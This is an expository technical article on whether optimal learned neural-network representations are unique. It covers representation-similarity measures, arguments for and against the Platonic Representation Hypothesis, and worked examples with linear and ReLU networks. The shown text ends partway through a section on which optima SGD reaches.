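# Are Optimal Learned Representations Unique, and How Do Near-Optimal Solutions Cluster?

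## What does it mean for two networks to have the same representation?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text, by adjusting many numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. Between the input and the answer, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of the input. Researchers have long asked whether networks trained separately end up with the same representation. One argument for expecting this is that if a task has a single best solution, all networks trained well enough should approach it and so represent the world alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this argument to support its claim that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on one shared statistical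 model of reality. The argument depends heavily on the meanings of "best" and "alike", both of which can be defined exactly in several ways.

### Weights, function and representation

A network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights. Each output of a layer is the activation of one unit (or neuron), and the number of units is the layer's width. An input's representation at a layer is the vector of that layer's activations. Researchers run a fixed set of N inputs through the network and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher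 and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines the representation as this matrix.

Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. It typically starts from random weights and takes many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. Designers often add a penalty, for instance on large weights, to favor some solutions over others. A global optimum is a solution with the lowest loss attainable under the stated objective, constraints and data. A near-optimal solution has a loss within a small amount ε of this minimum.

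Image classifiers and language models output probabilities, and two quantities from information theory measure how good those probabilities are. If p is the true distribution of answers and q is the network's, the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log q(x), is the average negative log-probability the network assigns to the answer that occurs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)), is the average amount by which log p(x) exceeds log q(x) when x is drawn from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. It equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the answers are and doesn't depend on the network. The lowest possible loss is therefore above zero whenever the answers are partly random. If a network's loss is ε above that minimum, its KL divergence from the true distribution,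 averaged over inputs, is exactly ε.

At the optimum, the weights, the function from input to output, and the representation in between may each be unique or not. The weights determine the other two, but networks that compute the same function can have different weights and representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with some algebra. Let X be the activations at some layer, and let the next layer compute σ(XW), where W is its weight matrix and σ its nonlinear function. Replace X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W by A⁻¹W. The two changes cancel, so the function stays the same even though the representation at the altered layer and some of the weights are different.

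Each position in a network's output has a fixed meaning, such as the probability of "dog", so we can compare two networks' outputs directly. The networks compute the same function if their outputs agree on every possible input. Agreement on a test set is weaker evidence because the inputs may be easy, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. The position of a hidden unit has no fixed meaning, so unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another. To compare representations, we must first decide which differences to ignore.

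### A ladder of permitted differences

We can make that decision formally by naming a set of transformations and treating two representations as equivalent if one of the transformations turns the first into the second. For example, a solution is "unique up to a rotation" if a rotation can turn any solution into any other. A similarity measure scores how alike two representations are, and it is defined by the set of transformations that leave the score unchanged. The usual sets can be roughly ordered from strict to lenient.

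Suppose a layer has two units, and a network assigns the activations (1, 1) to a photograph of a cat, (2, 1) to one of a dog and (1, 3) to one of a truck. The cat's activations are at distance 1 from the dog's and 2 from the truck's.

**Identical units.** Under the strictest standard, two representations are the same only if each unit gives the same number in both networks for every input. Subtracting one matrix from the other tests this, and any nonzero entry counts as a difference. This standard is too strict to be useful because it treats reordered units as a different representation. For example, a second network might assign (1, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1) to the three photographs, which is the first network's representation with the two units swapped. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that plugging one network's layers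 directly into another fails even when the networks differ only in the order of their units.

**Units reordered or rescaled.** If a network applies the same nonlinear function to each unit separately, reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the general form in a lemma. ReLU units can also be rescaled. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. Weight changes like these, which preserve the network's function, are called parameter symmetries.

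The test at this level is unit matching, which pairs each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that their activations agree as closely as possible over the inputs. The score is the average correlation between partners. It depends on whether individual units respond to the same things, but not on the order of the units or their positive scale, since rescaling a unit by a positive factor leaves its correlations unchanged. When the layers have different widths, a "soft" version divides each unit's match among several partners.

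**Rotation.** Rotating the plane in the example by 45 degrees makes each new unit a mixture of the two old ones. This lowers the unit-matching score, although the distances and angles between the photographs don't change. Anyone who cares about the geometry of the representation rather than individual units will want to ignore this difference. The Procrustes distance ignores it by finding the best alignment between the two representations. It is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q (rotations and reflections), where X and Y are the two activation matrices and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Reordering units is also an orthogonal transformation, so the Procrustes distance ignores that too. It does not ignore overall size or a constant shift unless the researcher removes them beforehand.

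Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a measure for neural networks, reaches a similar standard without searching for an alignment. For each network it builds an N-by-N table, the kernel, whose entries are the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. It then measures how well the two tables agree. With each unit's mean subtracted, the linear version is

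CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

which runs from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotations, reflections, constant shifts and a uniform change of scale, and it can compare layers of different widths. It gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, so two networks can score highly while disagreeing about fine detail.

**Any invertible linear map.** The next step also allows stretching and shearing. If the following layer can undo a linear map, as in the cancellation of A and A⁻¹ above, the map arguably makes no difference to how the network works. Rescaling units by different amounts also belongs here, because it changes distances and so isn't a rotation.

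Two measures are standard. Linear regression predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the units of the other and reports the fraction of variance explained:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

This score is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the predicting network Y, but not of the predicted network X, so swapping the two networks can change it. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is symmetric. It finds the weighted sum of units in X and the weighted sum of units in Y that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The result is unchanged by invertible linear maps of either network. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) describes unit matching as capturing the form of a representation at the level of single neurons, Procrustes as capturing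 its geometric shape, and regression as capturing its information content.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that a measure that ignores them gives the same score to every full-rank representation once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because an invertible linear map can then turn any full-rank representation of those inputs into any other. They also object that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, so a measure that ignores scale discards something that affected how the network learned.

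**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** is the most lenient standard in common use. It ignores exact geometry and compares only which inputs lie close together. For each input i, let S(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in one network and S′(i) the corresponding set in the other. The overlap is the average over all inputs of |S(i) ∩ S′(i)| / k, the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. Two unrelated representations of N inputs would score about k/(N − 1) by chance, or roughly 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours within each set. It also does not require the distances to those neighbours to agree, a point that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Huh and colleagues chose the measure partly for this leniency, remarking that how similar an orange is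 to Bill Gates may not be critical. It also works across media, given pairs of matching inputs such as pictures and their captions.

Neighbour overlap is weaker than agreement on all distances, but neighbour overlap and agreement up to an invertible linear map do not imply each other. Tripling the first unit in the example moves the photographs to (3, 1), (6, 1) and (3, 3). Regression still recovers the old positions perfectly, but the cat's nearest neighbour is now the truck, and with k = 1 the overlap falls to two thirds. Conversely, a nonlinear distortion that changes all distances but preserves their order leaves every neighbour set intact and can still lower CKA.

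*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of ordering precise by defining one criterion as stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. It shows that the criteria built on distances, rankings and neighbours form a lattice, a branching structure with agreement on all distances at the top. A pair of networks can meet one criterion and fail another, so two studies that report opposite answers about "the same representation" may have used different criteria.

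All these measures are computed from activations. Model stitching instead tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second through a simple trainable layer, keeps all other weights fixed, and measures how much performance drops. The type of joining layer determines which differences the test ignores. However, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Model Stitching* that this layer sometimes produces a representation that happens to work but differs from the one the second network expects.

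### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument from optimality comes apart into four claims.

1. One function is optimal. Under the given objective, constraints and data, exactly one function from input to output attains the lowest loss.
2. One optimal function means one representation. Any two networks that compute this function have the same representation at corresponding layers, up to a stated kind of transformation.
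3. Training comes close to the optimum. The networks that people actually train reach a loss within a small ε of the lowest attainable.
4. Closeness in loss means closeness in representation. If two networks are both within ε of the lowest loss, their representations differ little under the chosen measure, and the difference shrinks to zero as ε does.

The first two claims concern perfect networks, and the other two extend the conclusion to real ones. Huh and colleagues start by supposing that a globally optimal representation exists for standard objectives. If it does, larger models with enough data and better optimisation should find closer approximations to it. Two networks can have entirely different weights and still satisfy all four claims, provided that their representations match to the agreed standard.

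That standard has to stay the same throughout. A proof that the optimal representation is unique up to an invertible linear map does not establish that individual units match, or even that the same photographs are neighbours in both networks. Likewise, the fourth claim could hold for CKA, which emphasises the directions of greatest variance, but fail for a measure that weights all directions equally.

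## Why would a single optimum make learned representations alike?

Huh and colleagues develop the argument from a single optimum through three hypotheses about the training problem. Training searches a class of functions F, the ones a given architecture can compute, for the function f that minimises

average loss of f over the data + R(f),

where R(f) stands for any preference for simple solutions, whether the designers added it or it comes from the training method. The multitask hypothesis concerns the loss and the data, the capacity hypothesis concerns F, and the simplicity hypothesis concerns R.

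### More tasks leave fewer representations

Every task rules out the representations that can't support it. Huh and colleagues therefore expect fewer representations to work for many tasks than for a few. This is a version of the contravariance principle, which *Contravariance Theory* (2026) later made precise. Huh and colleagues also count training examples as constraints, and they treat a single objective such as next-word prediction as a large bundle of tasks. On this view, few representations meet all the constraints on a model trained on much of the internet.

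We can see the narrowing in a small linear network. The network compresses an input of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), into two, z = Wx, where W is a 2-by-3 matrix. It computes its answer to each task as a weighted sum v·z. When a task is to compute a·x for some fixed vector a, the network can answer perfectly only if a = Wᵀv for some v, which means a lies in the plane spanned by the two rows of W. Choosing a representation therefore means choosing a plane through the origin and a pair of axes within it.

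Suppose the only task is to report x₁. Any plane that contains the first axis preserves x₁, and these planes differ only in their angle θ around that axis. For every θ, the representation (x₁, x₂ cos θ + x₃ sin θ) gives perfect answers. At θ = 0° the network keeps x₂ and discards x₃, and at θ = 90° it does the reverse. Two inputs that differ only in x₃ get the same vector at 0° but different vectors at 90°, so no transformation of the first representation can recover the second.

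If a second task is to report x₂, the representation must contain both axes. Only the plane at θ = 0 does, so every perfect representation carries the same information. The choice of axes within that plane is still free. The representations (x₁, x₂), (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and (x₁, 10x₂) all work, because the readout weights can undo the difference. The optimum is unique up to an invertible linear map, but not up to rotation alone.

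If a third task asks for x₃, no plane contains all three axes and no perfect two-dimensional representation exists.

The solutions have gone from infinitely many planes to one and then to none. The tasks' independence matters more than their number, since a third task with target x₁ + x₂ would have ruled out nothing. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) makes the same point for any number of dimensions. If tasks depend on r shared features but span only r − 1 directions, the data contain no information about the missing feature, so a learner can fill its place arbitrarily.

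The multitask hypothesis thus requires tasks that keep adding new constraints and a model that can satisfy them all. It also requires the remaining solutions to be alike. Having few solutions isn't enough, because even two could have nothing in common.

### Larger models and the assumed optimum

When no perfect solution exists, there is still a lowest attainable loss. Suppose the three inputs in the example are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error on the three tasks. Whichever plane the network keeps, it discards one direction and has a loss of 1, so every plane is a global optimum. One optimal network might keep x₁ and x₂ while another keeps x₂ and x₃. If x₃ varied less than the other two, the plane of x₁ and x₂ would be the only optimum.

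With a third unit, the network can solve all three tasks perfectly, and every representation that allows this is an invertible linear map of the input. Huh and colleagues expect capacity to work this way. Two small models may each find the best function in their own class, but these functions can differ because neither class contains the true optimum. If the models are large enough that both classes contain the optimum, they can converge on it.

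The capacity hypothesis assumes, without proof, that a globally optimal representation exists. For models trained on different objectives, it also requires those objectives to have similar minimisers. Most importantly, the optimum must be unique up to the chosen kind of transformation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that the more capable of 78 vision models had more similar representations. This fits the capacity hypothesis, but it would also fit the multitask hypothesis.

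Extra capacity can make learned representations less alike. If a network with three units is trained on only the first two tasks, its third unit can encode x₃, a copy of x₁ or nothing without affecting the loss.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives a theorem that depends on uniqueness. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar vectors to paired observations, while a second term in the loss stops them from giving every observation the same vector. The theorem assumes an idealised world with finitely many states, where each medium, such as photographs or captions, shows every state in its own distinct way. If the pairs in both media link the same states equally often, training the photograph network and training the caption network are the same optimisation problem written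 in different coordinates, so a best solution to one is a best solution to the other. If best solutions are also unique up to a rotation, the two networks must agree up to a rotation, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

The last step assumes uniqueness, which Balestriero and LeCun prove for one form of the objective. Their loss is the squared distance between paired vectors, and the k units must be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. The pairs define a graph that connects related world states. The best solution uses the k leading non-constant eigenvectors of a matrix built from this graph, and it is unique up to a rotation if the last eigenvalue it uses differs from the next. The same condition applies in the planes example, where a single best plane exists only if the discarded direction matters strictly less than the two that the network keeps.

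Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that the gap can disappear in a case that helped motivate the theorem. If each pair consists of two observations of the same state, the graph never connects different states, and all its eigenvalues equal 1. Any k uncorrelated functions of the state with mean zero and variance 1 then achieve zero loss, so the outputs of two optimal networks can be entirely uncorrelated with each other. With 60 states and 8 units, the optimal solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, and rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of them.

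The theorem's uniqueness condition fails in Li's case, so the two results are consistent. Balestriero and LeCun's general model also allows pairs that link different but related states, and such pairs can produce a gap. But an optimum can exist and be reachable by a model without being unique.

### A preference for simple solutions

Huh and colleagues accept that networks can give the same answers on the training data and still differ internally. A network with a billion parameters could recognise a dog in a needlessly complicated way. They argue that deep networks nevertheless tend toward simple fits, and that this tendency grows with size. Explicit penalties, such as one on large weights, may account for part of the tendency. The rest would come from an implicit bias of the networks and their training.

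The two-task example shows what such a preference can add. Among the perfect solutions, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, counting both W and the readout weights. The representation (x₁, x₂) has two weights of 1 in W and two in the readout, for a total of 4. The representation (x₁, 10x₂) needs a weight of 10 and a readout weight of 1/10, which brings its total to 102.01. Rotating (x₁, x₂) leaves the total at 4. More generally, if A is the matrix whose rows are the task vectors, every cheapest perfect solution satisfies

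WᵀW = (AᵀA)^½.

This equation fixes the inner product between the representations of any two inputs, so the solution is now unique up to a rotation. It also rules out solutions in which a spare third unit carries x₃. If the penalty were on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, rotating the solution would increase the penalty, and only (x₁, x₂) would remain optimal, up to the order and sign of its units.

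The meaning of "simple" therefore affects how strong a uniqueness claim we can make. The simplicity hypothesis holds only if different networks favour the same kind of simplicity. Two architectures may not, since a function that is easy for one to compute may be hard for the other. The preference must also be strong enough to choose among optima that would otherwise tie. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which separately trained networks can align perfectly, but finds that most of the model's global minima are not aligned, so low loss alone does not explain the alignment in that model.

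### What competence at many tasks guarantees

The planes example uses tasks with numerical answers. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a related result for yes-or-no questions. A hidden point x\* in D dimensions describes the state of the world. Each of t measurements of x\* has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. An unknown function then transforms the measurements, and the network receives the results. The function may scramble the measurements, but it never maps two different ones to the same observation. Each task is to decide which side of a flat boundary x\* lies on.

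An optimal network must report the correct probability for every question, and this probability reveals a distance. Let μ be the average of the unscrambled measurements, which is the best estimate of x\*. If μ lies at a signed distance k from a boundary, the correct probability of "yes" is Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Inverting the formula gives

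k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability of "yes").

For example, with σ = 0.2 and four measurements, a probability of 84% means μ is about 0.1 from the boundary, on the "yes" side. If the boundaries point in at least D independent directions, these distances determine μ exactly, much as distances from several cell towers determine a phone's position. The network computes its outputs from its internal state, so that state must contain enough information to recover μ.

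The noise is essential because without it the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and a point close to a boundary would give the same answers as one far from it. Vafidis and colleagues also show that a linear map can approximately recover μ from the internal state when the outputs pass through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. With many randomly chosen tasks, the directions that encode the coordinates of μ become orthogonal.

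The theorem assumes that the classifier gives correct probabilities, that boundaries are flat in the hidden space, and that different measurements always produce different observations. For imperfect classifiers, Vafidis and colleagues show that the error in the recovered point should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks, if the classifier's errors average to zero and are independent across tasks. Independence is a demanding assumption because a mistake in the shared internal state could cause errors on many tasks.

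They tested the theory on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and on GPT-2-style transformers. After training each recurrent network on two-dimensional problems, they froze its weights and fitted a linear decoder to recover x\* using data from three quadrants. In the fourth quadrant, which the decoder had never seen, it explained a median 96% of the variance across five networks, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four. They also varied the numbers of tasks and dimensions. Results were poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions. With at least as many tasks as dimensions, the transformers did almost perfectly, while the recurrent networks improved more gradually in higher dimensions.

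Some results went beyond the theorem. Recurrent networks still learned a representation that supported linear decoding when flat boundaries alternated with curved ones, with a median of 94% in the unseen quadrant. Training with more noise improved decoding further but made the networks worse at the training tasks.

These results support the multitask hypothesis, but only for a limited kind of similarity. If a linear map can recover the same hidden point from each of two networks, both represent that point. Either network may also represent other things, and their individual units need not match. For instance, the recurrent networks had only about 10% of their units active at a time, whereas the transformers showed no such sparsity. Units in both typically responded to a mixture of the hidden coordinates.

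### Concentration as data accumulate

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each setting of the weights and updates it to a posterior probability as data arrive. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true distribution of the data. According to the paper, sufficiently expressive models must then learn the same function, and therefore aligned representations.

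A standard calculation shows that if one setting's KL divergence from the truth is larger than another's by an average of Δ per example, the odds in favour of the worse setting typically fall by a factor of about e^(nΔ) after n examples. With Δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. Enough data can therefore separate functions of almost equal quality.

More data doesn't make all models' representations alike, though. The paper also proves a "disunion theorem," which states that models that differ in how well they can approximate the truth learn distinct representations, and that their separation grows exponentially with dataset size. The argument therefore requires models with sufficient capacity.

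Posterior concentration on one function does not guarantee a shared representation. In the two-task example, (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, 10x₂) make identical predictions with suitable readout weights, so data cannot change their relative odds, and only the prior can favour one over the other. A Gaussian prior on the weights would do so, since it is equivalent to penalising their squares. Applying the result to ordinary networks also requires gradient descent to sample weights roughly from the posterior.

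### The Umwelt objection

All of these arguments assume that different systems have the same optimum. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that they generally don't. An Umwelt is the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, because ultraviolet patterns on flowers matter to its survival. Sharper perception isn't always better, since a human would need a brain about ten times as large to process the whole visual field as finely as its centre. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose data, architecture and objective correspond to an animal's senses, body and needs. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different features, and neither has a better model of the world.

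In the planes example, suppose one network has to output x₁ and x₂, and another x₁ and x₃. Each has a single best plane, but the two planes share only the x₁ axis. Both networks can therefore be optimal even though their representations match only along x₁. Bosch and colleagues predict this kind of partial alignment.

Despite this objection, two networks with the same objective, constraints and data might still converge, because the definition of a global optimum already includes those conditions. The objection does challenge the Platonic representation hypothesis, which extends the claim of convergence to networks trained on different data and objectives.

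Bosch and colleagues also argue that if every system were approaching one optimum, the remaining differences between representations should look like random error, but some are systematic. For example, most image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. However, the capacity hypothesis also predicts some systematic differences, because limited models with different function classes can have different best approximations. It would be more informative to test whether the differences shrink as models grow and take on more tasks. Bosch and colleagues expect some to remain, arguing that a bee with a larger brain and more data would not acquire human representations, but they offer no direct test of this prediction.

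They attribute much of the alignment found so far to a shared human environment. Vision models learn from photographs that people took, often using categories that people named, and many have architectures inspired by human vision. Huh and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own evidence, noting that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit available hardware. Training on echolocation, smell or other less human-centred data would help separate the effects of a shared human environment from those of a single optimum.

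Huh and colleagues set other limits on their claim. A caption can't fully convey the experience of a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech. Their mathematical result, in which similarity between representations equals pointwise mutual information, holds strictly only when every observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. Otherwise, they suggest, how closely the representations of two kinds of input can align is limited by the information the inputs share. In a preliminary test, they used a language model to shorten detailed image captions and found that the longer versions aligned better with vision models. They also exclude special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may benefit from shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

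One reply to the Umwelt objection is that optima should overlap more as systems take on more of the same tasks. If both networks in the last example had three units and had to report all three numbers, their representations would be the same up to an invertible linear map. Vafidis and colleagues also regard the range of tasks as the main cause of convergence, and add that limited energy might even help by discouraging activity that isn't useful for any task. Large language and vision models may meet these conditions increasingly well, but a bee has no reason to take on human tasks.

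Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share some representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which vision, touch and echolocation can all reveal. They attribute this to overlap between the animals' constraints rather than a tendency towards one ideal model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis that is easier to reconcile with this view, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations without necessarily recovering the structure of reality itself. How much the models share would then depend on how far their observations and tasks overlap.

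## Does an optimal function fix the representation that computes it?

Suppose two networks share an optimum and both reach it exactly, so that they compute the same function. The second step of the argument is that their representations must then match, up to some agreed kind of transformation. Deep linear networks are a good test of this because we can write down all their optimal solutions. They have several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, so a two-layer network computes W₂W₁x. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but many different hidden representations W₁x can produce the same function.

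### The same outputs from a different hidden layer

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose task is to reproduce its input. One optimal solution sets both weight matrices to the identity, which makes the hidden layer a copy of the input. As in the cancellation that Kornblith and colleagues describe, inserting an invertible matrix T after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the hidden vector from h to Th but leaves every output the same. For example, choose

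T = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]], which gives T⁻¹ = [[1, −10], [0, 10]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Three inputs then pass through the network as follows.

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0.1) | (1, 1) |

In the original hidden layer, the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) is (1, 1), at distance 1, while (0, 1) is 1.41 away. After the change, (0, 1) is the nearest neighbour, at distance 0.1. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers on these inputs is about 0.32, although the networks compute the same function. Linear regression still recovers either hidden layer perfectly from the other.

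The sum of squared weights rises from 4 in the original network to about 203 in the altered one. Nearly all of the increase is in the second layer, which has to multiply a difference by 10 because T shrank it to a tenth of its size. The larger weights also make the network more sensitive to errors, so an error of 0.01 in the second hidden unit now causes an output error of 0.14 instead of 0.01.

### How much freedom an optimum leaves

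Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network trained on squared error. They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. The optimal weights are then exactly those that satisfy

W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ,

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training data and Σᵧₓ is the average of yxᵀ. Together these weight settings make up the solution manifold.

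Inserting T explains only part of the freedom within this manifold. Some input directions vary in the data but don't affect the targets, and the first layer can pass them on as long as the second layer cancels them. If the task is to report x₁, for example, a hidden layer of (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂) works with readout weights of 1 and −5. A hidden layer that contains only x₁ works just as well, so two optimal networks may not be related even by an invertible linear map, as in the planes example with a single task.

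Braun and colleagues trained networks on 16 items arranged in a tree of categories, such as plants and animals. Each item had a random input vector and a target encoding the branches it belonged to. They found an optimal solution in which the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. The network still assigns every item to the correct categories, even though the distances between these vectors reflect the drawing rather than the tree.

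Braun and colleagues also took networks on random walks along the solution manifold, adding noise to the weights at each step and then moving them back to an optimal solution. They compared two networks by correlating the distances between hidden vectors in one with the corresponding distances in the other. For solutions with no constraint on the size of their weights or activations, they report that the correlations moved in and out of statistical significance, even though neither network's function changed. The simulation in the full paper used only four inputs, which gives six distances to correlate, so we should expect large swings. More inputs might have produced steadier correlations. But the freedom to change the distances follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on this simulation.

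Linear regression was also misleading because these networks had 16 hidden units, so an unconstrained representation of four inputs could predict almost any other representation, including that of a network trained on a different task. Kornblith and colleagues identified this problem in measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps. However, a representation that kept only relevant information predicted an unconstrained one poorly, even when both networks computed the same function.

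### Small weights and small activations

Agreement returns if we consider only the cheapest optimal solutions. Braun and colleagues study two definitions of cost:

- A minimum-weight-norm solution has the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of all squared weights.
- A minimum-representation-norm solution has the smallest ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H contains the hidden activations for all the training inputs.

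Minimizing either the weight norm or the representation norm leaves only rotations and reflections free, so it fixes the inner product between the hidden vectors of any two training inputs. When Braun and colleagues restricted their random walks to either kind of solution, the activity of individual units kept changing but the similarity scores stayed constant. Two networks that computed the same function matched perfectly if they minimized the same norm, but not if they minimized different ones, because minimizing each norm produces a different geometry.

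We can see the difference by writing out the inner products. Let M be the matrix that the whole network computes. Minimising the weights gives W₁ᵀW₁ = (MᵀM)^½, the same equation as for the cheapest solution in the planes example. The inner product between the hidden vectors of x and x′ is then xᵀ(MᵀM)^½x′, which depends on how the data encode each input. Minimising the representation norm instead gives

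K_hidden = (K_output)^½,

where K_hidden and K_output are the tables of inner products between the hidden vectors and between the outputs. The encoding of the inputs no longer appears, except through its effect on which outputs the network can produce. In the category task, the minimum-representation-norm solution therefore shows the tree clearly, while the minimum-weight-norm solution mixes it with the random input vectors. The two solutions coincide if the inputs are whitened, which means that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

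Braun and colleagues then ask what might lead a network towards one of these solutions. Performance on new data and robustness to input noise depend only on the function, so neither can favour one solution over another. Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the hidden layer. An error in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so large readout weights amplify it, and an error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden activations are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in loss is proportional to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, so minimum-representation-norm solutions are the most robust.

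### Networks with nonlinear units

We can't insert an arbitrary T into a ReLU network, because the ReLU stands between the two weight matrices. If we mix the inputs to two units and the ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, a later matrix usually can't undo the mixing. If every unit is needed, we may be able to do little more than reorder and rescale units without changing the function, but spare units allow many more changes.

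*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies this freedom in networks with one hidden layer. It collects a broad class of known parameter symmetries and proves that they all affect the hidden activations through three operations: adding, duplicating and scaling units. An added unit can have outgoing weights of zero, or several added units can cancel one another at the output.

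Adding a single unit can change which inputs have similar representations. Suppose a ReLU network's hidden layer represents three inputs as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A third unit with activations 0, 10 and 10 and no outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged, but it moves the first input about 10 away from the other two, which remain 1 apart.

Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by correlating a network's table of inner products with a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings. For ReLU networks, they prove that the range of possible scores grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If no input equals a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, those limits are the widest possible, so the same function can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference. For N inputs, N(N − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are enough,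 or 44 for ten inputs.

Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive-or, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six solutions with two ReLU units each. These fall into two families that give the right answers on the task but compute different functions on other inputs. The two families' tables of inner products are nearly uncorrelated. By adding units that don't affect the output, they made the table for a network from one family closely resemble the other family's table.

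Under certain conditions, minimising the squared weights again makes the table of inner products unique among networks related by these symmetries, whatever their width. It removes the contribution of units that don't affect the output and gives every other feature a weight that reflects its part in the function. All six exclusive-or solutions meet these conditions. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every way for two nonlinear networks to compute the same function, so representations could vary even more without such a penalty.

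The freedom also exists in networks trained on real images. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image. Preserving the predicted labels is a weaker constraint than preserving the whole function, but they also greatly changed the representation using transformations that preserve the function exactly.

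### Which optimum does training reach?

So far we have considered all optimal networks, but training might reach only some of them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* studies this in deep linear networks. It calls two hidden layers perfectly aligned if their inner products agree up to a constant factor, meaning the layers match up to a rotation or reflection and overall scaling.

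Almost all global optima fail this test. If a hidden layer has k units, an inserted matrix T has k² adjustable entries, while rotations combined with a change of scale have only k(k − 1)/2 + 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 units, that is 10,000 compared with 4,951, so a random T will almost certainly break the alignment.

All these optima have the same loss, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favors some over others. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes a step of finite size. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) build on earlier work to show that these two features act like an extra penalty on the size of the gradient.

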